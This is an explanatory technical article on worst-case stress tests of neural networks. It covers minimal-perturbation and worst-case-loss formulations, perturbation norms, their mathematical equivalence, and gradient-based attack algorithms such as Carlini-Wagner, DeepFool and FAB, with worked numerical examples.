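# Minimal-perturbation and worst-case-loss stress tests of neural networks

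## Two questions a stress test can ask

A trained neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses in a photograph, into a list of output numbers, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Developers usually judge a network by its average performance on ordinary inputs. A worst-case stress test starts from one ordinary input and searches nearby inputs for one that makes the output badly wrong. The tester can set how wrong the output must be and look for the smallest input change that makes it that wrong, or set how much the input may change and look for the worst output that results.

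Random noise is a weak substitute for either search. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hard to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Neural operators, which are networks that stand in for slow physics simulations in engineering, show a similar gap. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) summarises results in which Roy and colleagues altered fewer than 1% of the inputs to four neural operators and raised the relative output error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Random changes of equal magnitude almost never succeeded.

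### The two optimisation problems

In this section, f is the network and x is the original input, a list of n numbers. The network is already trained, so its parameters stay fixed and only the input varies. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use this set-up for images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where a grey-scale picture of h by w pixels is a list of h × w intensities between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of n numbers that the tester adds to x entry by entry to get the tested input x + δ. The perturbation size s(δ) is a single number for how large the change is.

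The output deviation D(δ) measures how far f(x + δ) is from a reference output that the tester chooses. For a classifier, the reference is normally the correct label. For other networks, it may be the output on the unchanged input. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) uses a trusted numerical solver's output for the changed input, because changing the input also changes the true physical answer.

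The tolerance τ is the output deviation at which the tester counts the result as a failure. The limit ε is the largest perturbation size the tester allows.

The minimal-perturbation form is then:

minimise s(δ) over δ, subject to D(δ) ≥ τ and x + δ being a valid input.

The worst-case-loss form swaps the objective and the constraint:

maximise D(δ) over δ, subject to s(δ) ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid input.

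The validity condition restricts the search to inputs that could exist. For an image, it requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1.

In the minimal-perturbation form, the tester fixes the tolerance and gets a perturbation size in the units of the input. The true minimum is the robustness radius of the network at x. In the worst-case-loss form, the tester fixes the limit and gets an output deviation in the units of the output. Both searches also return the perturbation itself, which engineers often want to look at first. The worst-case-loss search can always return a result, because a zero perturbation is within any limit, but the minimal-perturbation search has no solution if no valid input pushes the output as far as τ.

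Both questions can be answered by hand for a network with two inputs and one output, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose the deviation is the absolute change in the output, the size of a perturbation is its straight-line length, and the validity condition is ignored. The output changes fastest along the direction (3, 4), by 5 for each unit of length. If the perturbation's length is limited to 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which changes the output by 0.5. With a tolerance of 1 for the deviation, the smallest sufficient perturbation is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. Deep networks are nonlinear, so no such formula exists for them and an algorithm has to search for the perturbation.

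*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attack programs, derives the minimal-perturbation and worst-case-loss forms from one problem with two objectives, making the classifier as wrong as possible and keeping the perturbation small. These objectives conflict, so each form turns one of them into a constraint. A penalised form keeps both in a single expression, output deviation minus a weight times perturbation size, with no hard limit on either. Under some conditions, all three forms give the same information.

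### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Most tests measure perturbation size with one of four norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the changes. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one entry. For example, the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) changes two of four pixels, so its ℓ0 size is 2. Its ℓ1 size is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, its ℓ2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4. The table compares δ with a perturbation that spreads the change evenly.

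| Norm | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large in ℓ2. The concentrated change is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the even one is smaller in ℓ∞. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every entry doesn't change the number of nonzero entries, but it is usually called one. A claim that a network tolerates perturbations "up to 0.3" therefore means little unless the tester states the norm.

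The choice also changes how much damage a given limit permits. In the toy network above, a limit of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.4 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 0.7 under ℓ∞. The gap becomes much larger with many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the ℓ∞ case for a linear score with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. The worst perturbation moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. These small changes all push the score the same way, so it shifts by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a limit of 0.007, the shift is 10.5.

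For images, a norm approximates how noticeable a change is to a person, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. In other fields, the size of a change can represent how undesirable it is to the attacker. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, studied spam filters using a weighted ℓ1 size, which gives each feature of an email its own weight. A spammer can swap an ordinary word with little effect on the message, but deleting the link it was meant to deliver would defeat its purpose.

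The permitted set, meaning all the perturbations a test allows, doesn't have to be defined by a single limit. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies networks that replace simulations of heat and flow in nuclear plants. It allows at most k inputs to change, each by no more than ε, which could describe a few faulty or tampered sensors. A malware author faces a different kind of restriction, because the altered file must still work as malware.

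Results under one norm may not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to dense perturbations, which are spread over the whole input, can be much weaker against sparse ones. They add that the available benchmarks omit sparse perturbations.

### Misclassification as a special case

Most of the research concerns classifiers, where failure means a wrong label and "how far off" has no obvious meaning. It can be defined by the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. If the right label is "cat" and the network gives cat 4.1, dog 2.6 and fox 0.3, the margin is 2.6 − 4.1 = −1.5. If a perturbation then lowers cat to 3.0 and raises dog to 3.2, the margin becomes 0.2 and the network answers "dog".

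Misclassification corresponds to using the margin, the best wrong score minus the right one, as the output deviation and setting the tolerance to zero. The margin is not a distance, because it is negative whenever the network is right, but it can be used unchanged in both optimisation problems. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write the minimal-perturbation form this way, requiring the best wrong score to be at least equal to the right one. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, flip the sign, so that negative values mean an error, and require the wrong score to be strictly higher. The two constraints differ only at an exact tie. Under either, an input that the network already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so a classifier with 80% accuracy has a robustness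 radius of zero on a fifth of its inputs.

When the worst-case-loss form uses the margin as the deviation, the sign of the largest margin within the limit shows whether any permitted perturbation causes an error. A positive value means that at least one does. A negative value means that none does, provided the search found the true maximum.

Many attacks maximise a training loss instead. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label. It is generally higher when the network is wrong, but with three or more classes no single value separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, if the right class is listed first, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a correct answer with a loss of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong answer with a lower loss of 0.80.

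A tester can also seek one particular wrong label, which is called a targeted attack. Chan (2020) defines both forms for this case in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, requiring the chosen class's score to equal or exceed every other class's score. This is stricter than accepting any wrong label, so the smallest perturbation for a targeted attack is at least as large as the smallest for an untargeted one.

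### Gradients or queries

How a tester searches depends on their access to the network. A tester with white-box access can use the network's internals to compute the gradient in one backward pass. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each input number. A tester with black-box access, also called query access, can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, further divides query attacks by what the system returns. Score-based attacks use the network's confidence in each class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

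An attacker with only partial knowledge of the target network can train a substitute on similar data, use the substitute's gradients to build a perturbation, and then try it on the target. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run. Inserting code that never executes will not affect it, so the attacker has to know at least roughly what the detector monitors.

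A tester can ask either question with or without access to the model's gradients. Szegedy and colleagues used gradients to look for the smallest change, while Nelson and colleagues used only queries. Most worst-case-loss attacks follow gradients, but Square Attack, part of the widely used AutoAttack package, relies on random search. The true optimum is the same whatever the access, though a tester with less information may end up further from it. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* count both forward and backward passes as "queries", so a "query budget" in those works measures computing effort and does not imply black-box access.

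### Origins and names

Researchers asked both questions before applying them to deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after, and in 2005 they defined the "minimal adversarial cost" of a classifier, an early minimal-perturbation problem.

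Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the worst-case-loss form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper whose online copy dates from 2017. They minimised a detector's maliciousness score while keeping the altered sample within a maximum distance of the original. They noted that a sample just past the decision boundary would evade the detector, but that a slight adjustment of the detector's threshold would undo the attack. Szegedy and colleagues independently posed the minimal-perturbation question for deep image classifiers. They sought the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label while keeping every pixel valid. Goodfellow and colleagues then used a single gradient step to raise the training loss under an ℓ∞ limit.

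*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states the worst-case-loss test in general form, as the maximum of the loss over a set of allowed perturbations. It also trains the network's parameters to minimize that maximum.

Later authors have given these two forms several other names. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls them "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget" attacks.

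| Term | Other names in use |
|---|---|
| Minimal-perturbation form | minimum-norm (Pintor and colleagues), min-radius (Liang and colleagues), minimum distance (Chan) |
| Worst-case-loss form | maximum-confidence (Pintor and colleagues), max-loss (Liang and colleagues), fixed-budget (Cinà and colleagues) |
| Penalised form | soft-constraint (Pintor and colleagues), regularization-based (Chan) |
| Limit ε | perturbation budget (Scionis and colleagues), perturbation radius (Liang and colleagues), attack strength (Chan) |

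"Radius" is the name most likely to cause confusion. Liang and colleagues use it for the limit that the tester picks. They also use it in "robustness radius", which depends on the network and the input and has to be found by the tester.

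## How the two problems are related mathematically

The answer to each stress-test question depends on a number the tester sets, so each question defines a curve. For one input x, let L(ε) be the largest output deviation that a valid perturbation of size at most ε can cause. Let R(τ) be the robustness radius at x for the tolerance τ, or infinity if no valid perturbation reaches τ. Neither curve decreases, because a larger ε still permits every smaller perturbation, and a perturbation that reaches one tolerance also reaches every lower one.

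Such pairs of problems are much older than neural networks. Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander (2012), in *Variational properties of value functions*, give the example of Queen Dido's problem, which is to enclose the largest area with a curve of fixed length. The reverse problem is to enclose a fixed area with the shortest curve. With a straight coastline as one side, the solution to both is a semicircle. *Level-set methods for convex optimization* (2016) links the same swap of goal and constraint to portfolio theory, where an investor minimises volatility while requiring a certain return.

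### The inverse relation

For every limit and every tolerance,

R(τ) ≤ ε exactly when L(ε) ≥ τ.

Suppose first that L(ε) ≥ τ. Then some perturbation δ of size at most ε has a deviation of at least τ. This δ satisfies the constraint of the minimal-perturbation form, so the smallest perturbation that does so is no larger than δ, and R(τ) ≤ ε. Now suppose that R(τ) ≤ ε. Then the smallest perturbation with a deviation of at least τ has size at most ε, so L(ε) ≥ τ.

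Both steps assume that a best perturbation exists. One does if the deviation is continuous and the permitted set is a closed norm ball, meaning all perturbations of size at most ε. This remains true if pixels are restricted to the range from 0 to 1. The relation can fail if the tester scores each answer 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, because the deviation then jumps. Suppose a perturbation of size 0.3 produces an exact tie between two labels, the tester counts ties as correct, and slightly larger perturbations produce errors. The sizes of the failing perturbations then get arbitrarily close to 0.3 without reaching it, so their greatest lower bound is 0.3, yet L(0.3) is 0. Using the margin as the deviation and counting ties as errors removes the problem.

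An exact value of L at one ε bounds the robustness radius for every tolerance. If L(0.3) = 0.8, the radius is at most 0.3 for tolerances up to 0.8 and above 0.3 for higher tolerances. A tester who can solve only the worst-case-loss form can therefore find R(τ) by raising or lowering ε until L(ε) just reaches τ. Aravkin and colleagues developed their theory to justify this kind of procedure for recovering signals from noisy data, where one of the paired problems is often easier to solve than the other.

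### Flat stretches, jumps and whole steps

R jumps wherever L has a flat stretch. Suppose L rises to 0.4 at ε = 0.1, stays there until ε = 0.3 and then climbs again. A tolerance of 0.40 gives a robustness radius of 0.1, but a tolerance of 0.41 gives one above 0.3, because increasing ε from 0.1 to 0.3 adds no deviation. A tester who reports only the radius at 0.41 would miss that a perturbation of size 0.1 already produces a deviation of 0.40.

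The two forms can also return different perturbations on a flat stretch. At a limit of 0.2, the worst-case-loss form may return any permitted perturbation with a deviation of 0.4, including one larger than necessary. The minimal-perturbation form at a tolerance of 0.4 returns only those of size 0.1. Aravkin and colleagues prove that if the worst-case-loss problem at ε has a solution and every solution has size exactly ε, then R(L(ε)) = ε and both problems have the same solutions. The proof doesn't require convexity, so it covers deep networks. However, *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (2020) gives a one-variable problem in which the condition fails everywhere.

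Lorenz and Worliczek (2012) prove in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* that if one constrained problem has a unique solution, the other has the same unique solution at the matching setting. Any other solution to the second problem would be no larger and would raise the loss at least as much, so it would also solve the first problem, contradicting uniqueness.

L has no jumps when the deviation is continuous and the size is a norm, because raising the limit slightly adds only perturbations close to ones already allowed. Converting a tolerance to its radius and back then returns the same tolerance, so L(R(τ)) = τ for every τ that the network's deviation can reach and that is above its value at zero perturbation.

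Under ℓ0, L(R(τ)) no longer always equals τ, because size is the number of changed inputs and must be a whole number. For example, suppose the network is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and each input can change by at most 1. Changing one input can shift the output by up to 4, and changing both can shift it by up to 7, so L(ε) is 4 for 1 ≤ ε < 2 and 7 for ε ≥ 2. A tolerance of 5 requires two changes, so R(5) = 2 and L(R(5)) = 7. The relation between R(τ) ≤ ε and L(ε) ≥ τ still holds. The values 4 and 7 depend on the cap on each input's change. Without a cap, changing a single input could produce any deviation, and L(1) would be infinite.

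### The linear case and dual norms

This network's output changes by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, or w · δ with w = (3, 4), so doubling a perturbation doubles its effect. If there is no cap or validity condition and the reference is the unchanged output, both curves are therefore straight lines under the other three norms, with L(ε) = gε and R(τ) = τ/g for some constant g, the gain. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 10.

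| Norm | Gain g | R(10) | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | about 1.43 | (1.43, 1.43) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.5 | (0, 2.5) |

The gain is the dual norm of w, which Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, define as the largest value of w · δ over all δ of size at most 1. It can be worked out for each norm in turn:

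- Under ℓ2, w · δ is the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is at most 1, when δ points along w, so the gain is the length of w, √(9 + 16) = 5.
- Under ℓ∞, no entry moves by more than ε, so 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ is at most 3ε + 4ε. Moving both entries by ε achieves this, and the gain is 3 + 4 = 7.
- Under ℓ1, the entries share a total change of ε. Each unit spent on x₂ earns 4 and each unit spent on x₁ earns 3, so all of it should go to x₂, and the gain is 4.

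The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality gives |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p. Chan applies this bound to the minimal-perturbation form in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (2020) and to the worst-case-loss form in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (2020). If the size ‖δ‖p is fixed at ε, the deviation |w · δ| is at most ε‖w‖q, and if the deviation is fixed at τ, the size is at least τ/‖w‖q. The same direction of δ achieves both bounds, so the two solutions differ only in length.

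For a classifier, the line starts below zero. If the margin is −1.5 and has a constant gradient of (3, 4) with respect to the inputs, then L(ε) = −1.5 + gε. The smallest perturbation that reaches a tie has size 1.5/g, which is 0.3 under ℓ2, about 0.21 under ℓ∞ and 0.375 under ℓ1.

### Small perturbations of a nonlinear network

A deep network has no single w, but for small perturbations f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. It has one row per output and one column per input. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write J as a product over the layers. Each layer contributes its weight matrix, multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions (the nonlinear steps that follow the weights) at the current input.

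If the network has one output, J is a single row, the gradient, and the gradient's dual norm is the slope of L at ε = 0. Balda and colleagues solve both linearised problems for a classifier and find, as in the toy network, that the two perturbations point the same way and differ only in length. Under ℓ∞, the signs of the gradient's entries give the direction, as in the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Balda and colleagues also suggest measuring robustness by the average, over test inputs, of the score gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient. This measure takes little compute, but it only estimates the robustness radius, because the gradient's size can change as the input moves away from x.

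With several outputs, the gain is an operator norm, the largest length Jδ can have when δ has size 1. Suppose we add a second output, 4x₁ + 3x₂, to the toy network and measure the deviation as the Euclidean length of the change in both outputs.

- Under ℓ2, the worst direction is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ. Here it weights both inputs equally, and the gain is 7.
- Under ℓ1, the worst perturbation changes only the input whose column of J is longest. Both columns have length 5, so the gain is 5.
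- Under ℓ∞, the worst perturbation is at a corner of the box, with every input moved by the full ε up or down. Moving both up changes each output by 7ε, for a gain of 7√2, or about 9.9.

The number of corners to check grows from four with two inputs to 2ⁿ with n inputs, and the general ℓ∞ problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. With many outputs, even the linearised worst-case-loss problem can therefore be too hard to solve exactly. Storing J is also difficult. Balda and colleagues calculate that it would have about 8 × 10¹¹ entries for a network that takes in and returns colour images of 680 by 480 pixels.

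The linear approximation can also miss a perturbation's effect completely. If f(x) = x₁² and x₁ = 0, the gradient is zero and the linear estimate of R(τ) is infinite, but the true value is √τ. The gradient at δ = 0 is also zero, for any network, when the tester measures squared error against the network's own unperturbed output, because that error has its minimum of zero there. Balda and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the gradient at a random nearby point.

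### Putting a price on size

The penalised form maximises D(δ) − λs(δ), where the weight λ, called a multiplier, is the amount of deviation subtracted for each unit of size. The largest deviation available within a size limit ε is L(ε), so the problem is to maximise L(ε) − λε over ε. If the maximum lies inside the range of ε, at a point where L is smooth, the slope of L there must equal λ. When the slope is 3, raising the limit by 0.01 raises the largest deviation by about 0.03. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, derive the same relation from the envelope theorem, which describes how an optimal value changes with a parameter of the problem.

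Any solution of the penalised form also solves both constrained forms, for suitable limits. Let δ* be a solution of the penalised form for some positive λ. A perturbation no larger than δ* that caused more deviation would score higher, as would a smaller one that caused at least as much deviation. Neither can exist, so δ* solves the worst-case-loss form with the limit set to its own size, and the minimal-perturbation form with the tolerance set to its own deviation. This argument needs no convexity or smoothness. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" for this reason, but warns that it may not find a solution to every problem. *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019) proves the same one-way result for image recovery.

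The converse fails in an example with one input. Suppose the input can rise by any δ from 0 to 1, producing a deviation of δ³ and a penalty of λδ². The worst-case-loss form with δ limited to 0.5 returns δ = 0.5, where the deviation is 0.125, and the minimal-perturbation form with a tolerance of 0.125 returns the same δ. The penalised form does not return δ = 0.5 for any value of λ.

| λ | Score at δ = 0 | Score at δ = 0.5 | Score at δ = 1 | δ returned |
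|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −0.1875 | −0.25 | 0 |

The multiplier rule gives λ = 0.75, the slope of L at δ = 0.5 when size is measured as δ². With this λ, the score is level at δ = 0.5, but that point is its minimum on the interval. For any positive λ, the score either falls and then rises or falls all the way, so its maximum is always at an endpoint.

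On a graph of L against size, the penalised form can return only points that a string pulled tight over the top of the curve would touch. Both constrained forms can also return points on the curve below the string. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same point about training networks under constraints. In its example, x lies between 0 and π/2, and the task is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a cap c between 0 and 1. The answer is arcsin(c), but every fixed penalty weight gives 0 or π/2. Adapting the weight during the search recovers the right answer, provided the update rule has enough damping.

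Lorenz and Worliczek give an example where the trade-off curve is level at one point before improving again. The slope there is zero, so the matching weight would also be zero, but a zero weight does not penalise size. They also note that the converse holds under convexity, except for solutions that already minimise the constrained quantity. For stress tests, the corresponding condition is an ordinary norm and a concave deviation, meaning that the deviation midway between two perturbations is never below the average of its values at the two. L is then concave and has no dips, but a deep network's deviation need not be concave.

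The choice of penalty also matters. Under ℓ2 the toy network has L(ε) = 5ε. With a penalty of λε, the best perturbation is zero if λ is above 5, the score grows without bound if λ is below 5, and every length gives the same score if λ = 5. Chan shows that the ℓ1 version can likewise have no solution. Changing the penalty to λε²/2 gives the ℓ2 version the solution w/λ. With λ = 2.5 this is (1.2, 1.6), the smallest perturbation for a tolerance of 10. But if the tester also squares the deviation, as is common when the output is a number, the score becomes 25ε² − λε²/2. The best perturbation is then zero if λ is above 50, the score grows without bound if λ is below 50, and every length gives the same score if λ = 50.

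As a further safeguard, Carlini and Wagner's attack stops rewarding deviation once it has succeeded. In the notation used here, it maximises min(D(δ), τ) − λs(δ). Chan describes this as a soft version of the minimal-perturbation form. For the toy network under ℓ1 with τ = 10, every λ between 0 and 4 now gives a perturbation of exactly 2.5. In the cubic example with τ = 0.125, every λ between 0 and 0.5 gives δ = 0.5. The cap works because it puts a tolerance back into the problem, though an attack program still has to search for a suitable λ.

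### When the three forms are equivalent

Chan says in his overview lecture that the minimal-perturbation, worst-case-loss and penalised forms are equivalent, and that their parameters can be adjusted so that all three give the same optimal value. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) likewise say in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* that the forms have identical solutions for suitable parameters, but they state no conditions for this.

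The three forms can return the same perturbation, but their optimal values need not match, even in the linear ℓ2 example. With a tolerance of 10, a limit of 2 and a penalty of 2.5 × ε²/2, all three return (1.2, 1.6). Their optimal values are a perturbation size of 2, a deviation of 10 and a score of 5, respectively.

The minimal-perturbation and worst-case-loss forms return the same perturbations under fairly mild conditions. Both must measure deviation and size in the same way, the solver must find the global optimum, and the worst-case loss L, as a function of the size limit, must not be flat just below that limit. Many worst-case-loss attacks don't meet the first condition because they maximise cross-entropy, which can rank two perturbations differently from the margin. The penalised form also requires L to equal its upper concave envelope at the chosen limit. If several sizes are optimal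 for the same λ, as in the linear case with an unsquared penalty, the right perturbation is only one of several tied solutions.

Matching parameters exist under these conditions, but a tester can't usually know them in advance. The limit that matches a tolerance τ is R(τ), the answer to the minimal-perturbation problem. Both this limit and the matching weight vary from input to input. In Azizmalayeri and Rohban's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, attacks with a fixed limit changed every image by about the same ℓ2 amount. Their penalised attack, which used one weight schedule for all images, made larger changes to images that the network classified correctly with high confidence and almost none to those it confidently got wrong. So even when the two problems are equivalent for each input, using one fixed weight across a test set need not be equivalent to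 using one fixed limit.

The requirement for a global optimum is the hardest to meet in practice, because attacks that follow gradients can stop at a local optimum. In the cubic example with λ = 0.75, a search that increases the score in small steps ends at 0 if it starts from δ = 0.4 and at 1 if it starts from 0.6. Searches on the constrained forms can also get stuck, and at different points, because the search follows a different path on each form.

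Approximate searches therefore preserve only half of the inverse relation. If a tester finds, by any method, a perturbation of size 0.3 that causes a deviation of 0.5, then R(0.5) ≤ 0.3 and L(0.3) ≥ 0.5. A failed search does not prove that the radius is larger or that the worst deviation is smaller. Suppose a worst-case-loss attack with a limit of 0.4 reports a deviation of only 0.35 on the same input. An exact solver would have found a deviation of at least 0.5, because the perturbation of size 0.3 is within the limit. The attack missed this perturbation, and the tester can correct the result by substituting it.

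## How the smallest damaging change is found

No known method computes the robustness radius of a large network exactly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) notes that the minimal-perturbation problem is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers. A mixed-integer program can solve it for some networks, but this takes too much computation at the sizes people use. Testers therefore run attack programs that look for a small perturbation without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. Nearly all of these programs attack classifiers, so in this section the output deviation is the margin and the tolerance is zero.

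### Why the constraint is the hard part

In the worst-case-loss form, the network appears only in the objective. The constraint is a simple shape, such as a ball of radius ε, so a search that steps outside it can return by projection, which means moving to the nearest allowed point. For example, under an ℓ2 limit of 0.4, projection multiplies a perturbation of length 0.5 by 0.8.

In the minimal-perturbation form, the constraint is that the network must make an error. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that no simple projection can enforce this, because finding the misclassified input nearest to the original is the problem the tester wants to solve.

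The search usually starts from a perturbation of zero, which is the smallest possible but violates the constraint unless the network was already wrong. The search therefore has to enlarge the perturbation until the label changes, then shrink it while keeping the error. The label can't guide this search because it stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary, so gradient-based solvers replace it with a smoother quantity, such as the margin or the cross-entropy loss.

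### Penalty methods

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They minimised

c × size(δ) + loss(x + δ, target label),

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Their solver was L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from recent gradients, in a version that handles upper and lower bounds directly. A line search repeated the whole optimisation for different values of c. The paper describes the goal as the minimum c that yields the target label, but c multiplies the size here, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still succeeds. The method is exact for convex losses and approximate for neural networks.

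Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and changed its parts. They put the weight on the loss instead of the size, and minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(best other score − target score, 0).

The scores are the logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, which is the cap described in the previous section.

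The linear classifier from the previous section, with margin −1.5 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ and a radius of 0.3, shows the effect of c. The best direction is (3, 4), and for a perturbation of length t in that direction, the objective is t² + c × max(1.5 − 5t, 0). If c is below 0.12, the minimum is at t = 2.5c, where the classifier is still right. If c is 0.12 or more, the minimum is at exactly t = 0.3. A large c is harmless in this example, but on a deep network it makes the first gradient steps reduce the loss as quickly as possible without regard to the perturbation's size, and the search can settle in a poor local optimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c at which the attack succeeded. In 70% of their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found at any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

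Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on the same digits. With randomly chosen target labels, the average ℓ2 size of the change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit gap. Three losses built on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time, because probabilities barely change near a confidently classified input. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the time the search reaches the adversarial example.

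To keep pixels valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w without bounds. Clipping pixels after each step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, but it did slightly better with the logit gap, at 3.41. They also rounded each finished image to the 256 brightness levels of an image file. When rounding broke an attack, they repaired it by adjusting single pixels.

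Penalty methods need only a differentiable loss and a differentiable measure of the change's size, but they have to repeat the search for many weights because the best weight varies between inputs. In tests by Rony and colleagues, the best weight c for different digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each. Even with nine weights and 10,000 steps each, the search in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) found an error for only 3% of digits on one robustly trained network.

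### Repeated linearisation

A second family has no weight to choose. It treats the network as linear near the current input, solves that easy problem exactly, and repeats from the new point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the formula for the distance from a point to a plane. If M is the margin and ∇M its gradient, the shortest ℓ2 step to the estimated boundary is

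step = −M ∇M / ‖∇M‖₂².

With several classes, DeepFool computes a separate margin for each wrong class, divides its absolute value by the length of its gradient, and steps towards the class with the smallest result. It stops when the label changes, then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the input is past the boundary.

A curved boundary shows the weakness of stopping there. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, no bounds on their values, and the margin

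M(δ) = δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ + δ₂² − 1.

The smallest perturbation that reaches a tie is about (0.352, 0.593), with length 0.690. At δ = 0, the margin is −1 and the gradient is (1, 0.5), so DeepFool's first step is (1/1.25) × (1, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.4). The margin there is 0.16, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. Its perturbation has length 0.894, about 30% longer than the smallest one.

DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested both on a small digit-recognition network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and L-BFGS took more than four seconds. DeepFool also found slightly smaller perturbations. They acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest one.

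Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, keeps the linearisation but continues after the first error. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Linearise the margin at the current point and find the nearest estimated boundary.
2. Project both the current point and the original input onto that boundary, respecting the pixel limits. DeepFool ignores the limits in its projection.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, with a slight overshoot.
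4. If the network now errs, record the point and move it 10% of the way back to the original input.

The projection of the original input moves the search towards small perturbations. Its weight is low when the current point is near the boundary, because the linear estimate is reliable only near that point. In the curved example, FAB's first error without the overshoot is also at (0.8, 0.4). The backward step gives (0.72, 0.36), and the new linear boundary passes closest to the original input at (0.454, 0.554), a perturbation of length 0.716. FAB gives that point a weight of about 0.03 in this step, so it reduces the perturbation over many iterations. After the last iteration, FAB uses three more forward passes to search for a closer error on the line between the best point and the original input.

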